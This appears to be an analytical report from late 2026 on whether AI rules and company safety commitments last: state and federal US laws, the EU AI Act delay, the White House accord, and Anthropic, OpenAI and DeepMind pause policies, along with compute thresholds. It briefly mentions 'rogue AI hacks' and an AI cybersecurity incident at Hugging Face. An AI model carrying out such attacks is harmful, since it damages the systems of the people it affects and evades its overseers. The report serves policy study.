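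The older chip limits, introduced in October 2022 and tightened by Biden's government a year later, survived the change of president, and the new administration at first went further. In April 2025 it required Nvidia to get a licence before selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the existing limits. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales.

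In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, in return for 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department relaxed its licensing policy to match in January 2026. Nine months earlier, the same administration had stopped sales of the H20.

### Attempts to override the states

A president cannot repeal a state law, so opponents of state AI rules turned to Congress to preempt them. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. That autumn, Republican leaders tried and failed to add a similar one to the annual defence bill.

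Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify the state AI laws it considered onerous and to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them.

Congress tried again in June 2026 with the Great American AI Act, this time drafted by a Republican and a Democrat, Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft combined a three-year preemption of state laws with regular audits of the leading developers, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

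By early December 2026 Congress had passed no general preemption of state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has contested every federal attempt to override them since the December 2025 order and argues that no president or agency can erase these laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Its argument is well supported for a president acting alone but more open to dispute for agencies, since courts have let agencies override state law where Congress gave them that power.

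### California and New York

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in September 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and Trump's December 2025 order did not suspend it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that a class action against OpenAI over a hack of the AI company Hugging Face cites the act.

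New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, days after Trump's order, on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments dropped the ban on release, cut the maximum fine to $3 million and brought most of the text close to California's. New York kept a tighter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

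In both states, a Democratic legislature passed a rule and a Democratic governor weakened it before it became binding on anyone. Studies of how long laws last would miss this, because they measure from the date a law passes. SB 53 may look durable partly because Newsom had already vetoed the version that companies most opposed.

### Colorado's law that never took effect

Colorado's AI Act covered AI used in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and health care, so it is a less direct guide to limits on frontier models. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 while expressing "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Polis later supported the proposed ten-year federal moratorium, which would have stopped Colorado from enforcing the act. The state's attorney general opposed the moratorium.

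Colorado's AI law was due to take effect in February 2026, but the legislature delayed it to 30 June, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Trump's December 2025 order singled the law out as "excessive State regulation". In April 2026 a large AI developer sued, and the Justice Department joined the case on its side, according to *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026). EPIC identifies the developer as xAI, Elon Musk's company. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026).

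Legislators introduced a replacement four days later. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May. One of its main sponsors, Senator Robert Rodriguez, had also sponsored the original.

The replacement law removes the duty to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, along with the requirements for risk management programmes and yearly impact assessments. Companies must still tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them. People can correct wrong data and, in some cases, ask for a human to reconsider the decision. The new law also covers some simpler software that the old one did not.

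Federal pressure alone does not explain the retreat. Polis had doubts from the start, and he called a special session in 2025, months before Trump's order, partly to consider changes. The lawsuit and the court's decision probably affected the timing of the legislature's action more than its direction.

### Brussels moves its deadlines

The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties starting in stages. Bans on a few practices applied from February 2025, and duties on general-purpose models, including those trained with more than 10^25 operations, applied from August 2025. The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices, were to start later.

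The European Commission proposed a package of changes, the Digital Omnibus, on 19 November 2025. Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to ComplexDiscovery. Under the new dates, given in a Council statement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and the rules for those built into products apply from 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley says the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

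According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the package also tightens parts of the act by adding prohibited uses and expanding the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's own regulator. One new prohibition covers generating sexual images of people without their consent. Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, says the changes mainly affect deadlines and leave the act's basic approach intact.

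Whether this delay counts as weakening depends partly on what happens in 2027. The Commission postponed the rules mainly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and a rule does little if nobody knows how to follow it. But the postponement also gives opponents another 16 months to ask for a further delay.

### An accord from an administration that opposed rules

In 2026 the Trump administration began asking AI companies for safety measures, although it still did not want to regulate them. In June, CGTN (2026) reported an executive order directing the Treasury and two security agencies to form a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, in voluntary collaboration with industry. A week earlier, David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, had called unnecessary regulation the biggest threat to American innovation.

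A larger step came on 29 September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title is misleading because "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls on their models' capabilities and behavior, outside evaluation, and review by a committee of each company's board.

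The White House set dates for these promises after a meeting with the companies on 3 December. According to a Reuters report, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company has agreed to:

- form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its controls by 31 December 2026;
- have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027.

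The companies also "will aim to" have the board committee review their compliance by the later date.

All of this is voluntary. Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Trump still opposes federal legislation, and when asked how the government would respond to misuse, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that an administration task force oversees the accord and adopted a formal charter in October.

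Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees a path towards a standard for self-regulation and calls it "in many ways a positive step", but notes open questions. Neither reaction is surprising, since Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama and Londono writes for the Cato Institute, which favours limited government. The December terms support Wheeler's description, because each company hires its own auditor. The terms also set dates that outsiders can check, which many voluntary promises lack.

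The accord closely resembles the voluntary commitments, including on outside testing of their models, that Biden obtained from 15 companies in 2023 before issuing his executive order. All of the accord's six signatories except xAI had made those earlier commitments. Both administrations ended up asking for safety tests and outside scrutiny, although Trump began by revoking Biden's order. Counting how long each document lasted would miss this continuity.

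### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 54 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 House seats. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and Trump remains president until January 2029.

The result makes preemption harder, because from January a bill to override state AI laws will need Democratic leaders to bring it to a vote. But Democrats still won't be able to pass AI rules by themselves. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. The party will be about 35 votes short of that in the House.

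In Tsebelis's terms, each side can block the other, and deadlock favours existing law. That protects SB 53 and the RAISE Act from Congress, but not from the courts or the state legislatures that passed them. It also leaves the accord as the main federal arrangement for frontier models. Democrats are not fully united on preemption, since Trahan co-wrote the June draft and Polis wanted a longer moratorium than it proposed.

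### Do statutes last longer, or are they only younger?

The table compares these rules by legal form, as of 5 December 2026.

| Rule | Form | Time until first cut back, or age if intact | What happened | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order | Executive order | 15 months | Revoked | New president |
| AI Diffusion Framework | Agency rule | 4 months | Dropped two days before most duties began | New president |
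| H20 licence requirement | Agency decision | 3 months | Reversed | Same president |
| Colorado AI Act | Statute | 15 months | Delayed, then replaced at 24 months | Same governor |
| EU AI Act | EU regulation | 24 months | High-risk rules postponed | Same Commission president, new Parliament |
| RAISE Act | Statute | None | Softened as a condition of signing | Same governor |
| SB 53 | Statute | 14 months | In force | – |
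| White House Accord | Company promises | 2 months | First deadline on 31 December | – |

The executive measures at the top of the table ended quickly, but the table is weak evidence that statutes last longer. SB 53 is 14 months old, and Biden's order was still in force at that age. The RAISE Act is less than a year old.

This reveals little about the risk of repeal. Under the earlier survival formula, two laws would both get through their first year about 95% of the time if each had a 10% risk of repeal per four-year term, spread evenly over the term, and about 84% of the time if the risk were 30%.

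A rule's age is also the wrong measure of its durability if most of the danger comes when power changes hands, as it did for Biden's order. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has yet been through a change of governor. California will have a new governor in January 2027, because Newsom has reached his term limit, and so will Colorado. A governor who opposed SB 53 could not repeal it alone, because repeal requires a vote of the legislature.

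The preemption fight is better evidence of durability than the rules' ages. In the closest comparison, Biden's order and SB 53 both use a threshold of 10^26 operations and mainly require developers to provide safety information. Trump ended Biden's order with a signature. He has wanted to override state laws like SB 53 since at least 2025, but he needs Congress to do it, and Congress has not agreed. California's law has therefore survived a determined opponent. This is weaker evidence about a federal statute, because no state government would stand behind it and a president would control its enforcement. Not every state law can withstand federal pressure either, as Colorado's retreat shows.

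### Reversals without an election

Elections do not seem to be the main danger to AI rules, since several reversals happened without a change of government. Trump's cancellation of Biden's rules did follow one, but Colorado had the same governor throughout, Hochul softened a bill from her own party, and the Trump administration reversed its own policy on the H20 chip within three months. With the accord, a president who had campaigned against AI regulation moved towards more control.

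Elections could still have had an indirect effect. Colorado was under pressure from the federal administration elected in 2024. Trump signed the accord five weeks before the midterms, and politicians often change policy to avoid losing an election. But recent events are at least as good an explanation. Duball describes concern reaching "a boiling point" after a run of AI cybersecurity incidents, with some developers asking for a slower pace. Merkel's reversal on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident is a precedent.

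The timing of the cuts suggests another explanation, the commitment problem described earlier, which can arise without a change of government. The Commerce Department dropped the Diffusion Framework two days before companies had to comply with most of it, Colorado replaced its law 47 days before the start date, and the EU's postponement came into force six days before the delayed rules were due to apply. Before a rule takes effect, nobody has closed anything or changed products to comply, so the cost of restarting (R in the earlier condition) is close to zero, while the costs of keeping the rule are about to begin.

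The Omnibus kept the EU AI Act's main duties on general-purpose models, which had already begun, and postponed its high-risk rules, which had not. Legislators tend to give companies more time to prepare for more demanding duties, so the high-risk rules may have been vulnerable because they were demanding rather than because they started later.

The next start date is 1 January 2027, when the RAISE Act and Colorado's replacement law both take effect. Neither state's legislature begins its regular session before then, so a late change is most likely to come from the courts. Davis Wright Tremaine warns in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's pending lawsuit could still delay Colorado's law.

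## Do AI companies keep promises to pause?

There is little evidence, because no AI company has said that its written policy required it to stop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had made the most explicit promise to pause, but withdrew it in February 2026. Nine months later, it delayed training its next model anyway.

These promises are conditional. A company names a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model with that capability would need. If a model has the capability before the safeguards are ready, the company promises not to release it or, in stronger versions, not to train a more powerful one. A company gives up nothing by promising this if it expects no danger soon. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies similarly promised governments that, in the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model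 at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds the companies had set.

The company itself decides whether a model has reached the capability and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can also rewrite the promise.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outpaced its safety procedures, according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

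The October 2024 version kept this duty but loosened the tests around it. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company stopped specifying its tests in advance and moved full assessments from every three months to every six. It also dropped a fixed safety margin between tested models and the danger threshold. Anthropic had practical reasons, such as finding that the three-month schedule made teams test often instead of thoroughly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as in force in May 2025, allowed the company to deploy or store a model that had passed a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place. By then, if the safeguards were late, the company could use interim measures before resorting to a pause.

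Version 3.0 removed the duty in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

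The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and it has to catch up with them. Neither situation covers a close race against at least one careless rival, which is probably when a pause would be hardest to keep and most valuable. Pausing under the first commitment would also shrink Anthropic's lead, and the commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes that lead is significant, so a company three months ahead could pause for about three months.

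An April 2026 revision added that Anthropic might pause in other circumstances too. That leaves the option open but creates no duty.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. The April 2025 version kept only the high and critical levels. A high-risk model needs safeguards before release, and a critical-risk model needs them during development. OpenAI promised to halt development at the critical level until it had worked out what safeguards would be enough.

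The same revision allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, was less strict from the start. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or take other precautions such as more precise tests. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar protections.

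All three companies make some allowance for rivals. OpenAI's is the narrowest, since it applies only if a competitor has already released something dangerous. Google can cite competitors' failure to adopt similar rules, and Anthropic no longer has a general duty to pause that it would need to relax.

### What happened at the thresholds

| Date | Company | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make chemical or biological weapons | Stronger safeguards, release the same day |
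| July 2025 | OpenAI | Treated ChatGPT agent as High risk in biology | Stronger safeguards, release the same day |
| August 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached a warning level for weapons knowledge | Released with extra safeguards |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High risk in cybersecurity | Released with extra safeguards |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | AI-accelerated progress | Next training run delayed three weeks later |

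In the first four cases, the companies judged that their safeguards were ready, so their policies did not require a pause. The policies may be working as intended, because a company that knows it will need safeguards has a reason to build them early. But a company can also make the standard easier to meet. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by employees, which is plausible, but making the change so close to the release raises doubts about the reason for it.

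The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex by omitting safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. The dispute has legal stakes because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The law also lets them change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, so they must keep a promise only until they rewrite it.

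### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" twice the normal rate of progress, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely. In the policy's example, available compute and the efficiency of methods each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

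*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic disclosed that it had met this threshold. In the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", as well as on its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom.

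Outsiders can only partly check this judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and calculated from the unredacted version that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. In METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

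Under the policy, meeting the threshold calls for ambitious security research, full logging of important AI development work, and systematic checks of how Claude behaves, but not a pause. Anthropic must also get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It reached a version of that goal in October, nearly three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

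Even so, on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, and that it had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*). He called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

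Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research better ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), a critic who wants development to stop, supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability. If so, the promise would add 84 days in total, while Amodei's recommendation would add about 12 to 18 months.

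### Scores for earlier promises

The best study of compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. It scores 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight voluntary commitments that companies made to the Biden White House. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights (the files a thief would need to copy a model), the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

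A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that had good security but disclosed little about it would score badly. The commitments also did not include a pause. The scores are therefore better evidence of whether outsiders can verify a promise than of whether a company would keep an expensive one.

The Seoul commitments include a promise to stop, but outsiders can more easily check the promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed the commitments, and by the end of 2025 METR listed 12 with a published framework. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing safety information about it. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

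### Learning, or a promise its maker could rewrite?

Anthropic (2026) said version 3.0 came from more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Holden Karnofsky, an employee who argued for the change, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He accepted that it had been easy to get the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

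Some people had relied on the impression that the policy was binding. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying "on more than a dozen occasions" that it bound the company. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and he asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep.

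Learning from experience explains some of the revisions well. Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated research several times because it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Detailed safeguards written in 2023 for models nobody had yet built were also bound to contain mistakes. Not every change loosened the policy. An April 2026 revision let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses most of the company's directors, request external reviews of risk reports.

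This explanation is less convincing for the decision to drop the duty to pause. Anthropic already knew in 2023 that rivals might not follow, which is why it included the warning. By 2026, the thresholds were closer and a pause would have meant giving up more. This is a fairly clear case of the commitment problem, and the timing resembles that of the AI laws that legislators postponed or replaced shortly before they were due to take effect. The November delay counts somewhat against the most cynical reading, since Anthropic gave up something real without a binding rule requiring it to. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and could end it at any time.

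### Rivals, investors and new leaders

Companies don't hold elections, but other pressures lead them to reconsider old promises, and competition is the most constant. Each time a rival releases a better model, a paused company has more to lose by waiting, and it can restart easily because it still has its chips and researchers. Whether it keeps its promise therefore depends mainly on how much breaking it would damage the company's reputation.

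In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Amodei says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If so, competition for staff can support a promise that competition for customers undermines. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company leading this "Race to the Top" also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

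New leaders may feel less bound by promises they did not make. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it adopted the original policy. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI. That November, its board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days and most of the directors who had removed him left. Both leaders of the research team resigned in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share of computing power.

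Investors gained more influence over Anthropic when its shares began trading in November 2026, but they cannot easily replace its leaders. According to Anthropic's *S-1/A-3*, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The board approves changes to the safety policy after consulting the trust. Investors therefore could not force the company to keep or abandon a pause.

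In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that the company's core business plan is AI that improves itself, and that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic's six-week delay a month later showed that the claim about slowing down was too strong. Investors can still sell their shares if they dislike a delay, but they did not seem to mind this one. The shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, linked the rise to the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year-long delay.

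Listing on a stock exchange also makes a company legally liable for what it tells investors. Anthropic can rewrite its safety policy, but shareholders can sue if its prospectus is misleading. This may be why the threshold finding appeared first in the prospectus. Securities law makes it riskier for a company to hide a broken promise, but does not stop it from breaking one openly.

### Promising together

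If rivals are the main reason to abandon a pause, a joint promise should be easier to keep. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" that developers would not cross until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). The main measure would be perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

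OpenAI reports the natural logarithm of perplexity. It fell from about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7) for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1) when models began solving open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 (a perplexity of about 2).

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed shared measures but pointed out that perplexity does not capture the later stage of training, when developers reward a model for good answers. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have nearly the same perplexity score before that stage, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore push companies to do more of the later training, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Each company also measures perplexity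 on its own private code, so the numbers are not comparable.

Pauses are also hard to verify. OpenAI's leaders wrote on 30 November that they had paused training and evaluation of their top models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). They named no outside body that had checked this. Kaplan's proposal includes evaluators who work inside the companies, and Anthropic has already begun to let some in. Unless its rivals do the same, each company will have to take the others' word that they have stopped.

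## Can a compute threshold outlast the technology it measures?

A compute threshold can remain law for decades, but the capabilities it covers will change. The best available estimate is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that once took 10^26 operations takes a tenth as many after about 15 months, so developers can reach it while staying well below a 10^26 threshold. The threshold needs regular revision to keep covering the same capabilities, and whoever has the power to lower it can usually raise it too.

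### Sixfold a year

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given capability with less training compute. Measuring it means comparing models from different years, which is difficult because most tests of AI become too easy within a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests) on one scale. A model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty matches its capability, and more on easier ones. Models that never took the same test can therefore be compared through other models whose results overlap with theirs.

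They then assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute and on the quality of its methods:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b stands for the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family used a single training recipe, so its members differed mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

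e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

A capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^26 / 6^t after t years, or about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years and 4.6 × 10^23 after three.

The estimate is highly uncertain, mostly because the three families gave different values of k. The table shows how the result changes with the yearly gain.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where it comes from | Compute needed after two years | Time for the line to lose a factor of ten |
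|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | Bottom of the full range | 10^26 | Never |
| 4× | Llama 2 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 20 months |
| 6× | Central estimate | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 9× | Models with the best methods, instead of the most capable ones | 1.2 × 10^24 | 13 months |
| 20× | Llama 3.1 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |
| 50× | Top of the full range | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure, which produces the top of the range, but had no strong reason to exclude it. The exact rate matters less to a legislator than the wide range suggests. At any rate between fourfold and twentyfold a year, the threshold loses a factor of ten in less than two years, well within one term of office.

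Algorithmic progress may now be faster than its average rate. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Some of that speedup could come from extra compute, so it doesn't show that the rate of algorithmic progress has doubled.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold of 10^26 as Biden's order of October 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, the threshold would have had to be near 3 × 10^24 by then to catch the capabilities Biden's order targeted. This assumes that a given capability stays equally dangerous. Defences also improve, for example when companies fix the software flaws that an older model could exploit, so the right threshold may fall more slowly than the compute requirement.

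### More companies above the line

Growing budgets have the opposite effect. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns of "scope creep", since better computing technology and continued investment could push more models above the threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast in 2025 that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with the number of new ones rising each year. That forecast may be too high if developers are becoming more efficient than outsiders assumed.

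Every company that crosses the threshold has a reason to want it raised or repealed, even if its model is unremarkable by then. The American minimum tax is a precedent. Congress created it in 1969 after learning that 155 people with high incomes had paid no federal income tax. Congress did not index later versions to inflation, and by 2012 about four million households were paying. Some 30 million would have paid without the temporary fixes Congress kept passing. Congress indexed the tax in January 2013, and in 2017 it raised the exemptions so far that only about 200,000 households still paid. The tax survived, which suggests that a threshold covering too many people is more likely to be loosened than repealed.

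The two kinds of drift call for opposite corrections. Anthropic wants a lower threshold so that the law keeps covering dangerous models. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also argues that California should keep updating its definition of "frontier", but to reflect the growing capabilities of companies entering the market, which would probably mean a higher threshold. Both have a point, because a fixed threshold can miss a dangerous model from an efficient developer and cover a mediocre one from a wasteful developer. Operation counts measure only one ingredient of a model, and JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists others, including data quality and training methods.

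### Most of this year's Claude models were under the line

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He also wrote that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, cites a clarification that the figures include the later stage of training.

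The effect under SB 53 depends on whether a duty applies to a company or to a model. Under the definitions in California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single model above the line. Anthropic probably qualifies through its largest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's statement is consistent with Claude Fable and Claude Mythos having used more than 10^26 operations. But the duty to publish a transparency report with each release applies only to frontier models, so SB 53 did not require one for most of the Claude models released this year. Anthropic publishes similar reports for those models voluntarily. A company whose models all stayed below the line would have no duties under the law.

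Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 FLOPs threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) also found that SB 53 did not cover the incident. A lower threshold might not have been enough, because the law also defines reportable incidents narrowly.

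The disclosure may also affect the sixfold estimate. If outsiders overstated the compute of recent models more than that of older ones, they understated how fast methods were improving. An equal error for all years would not change the estimated rate.

The problem for an international pause is finding the computers. backslashN calls the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, one that takes 30,000 H100 chips today would take only about 830 two years later, running for just as long, and a government would find those much harder to detect. Nesov is less alarmed, since much depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities turn out to need.

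### Who can revise the number

In Europe, the power to change the threshold belongs mainly to the Commission. Article 51 of the AI Act requires it to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including algorithmic improvements. An amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. A model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer can argue that it does not, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or number of users. This makes the European threshold the easiest to correct. But the Commission also proposed the delay to the act's high-risk rules, so supporters of strict limits cannot assume that it will only tighten them.

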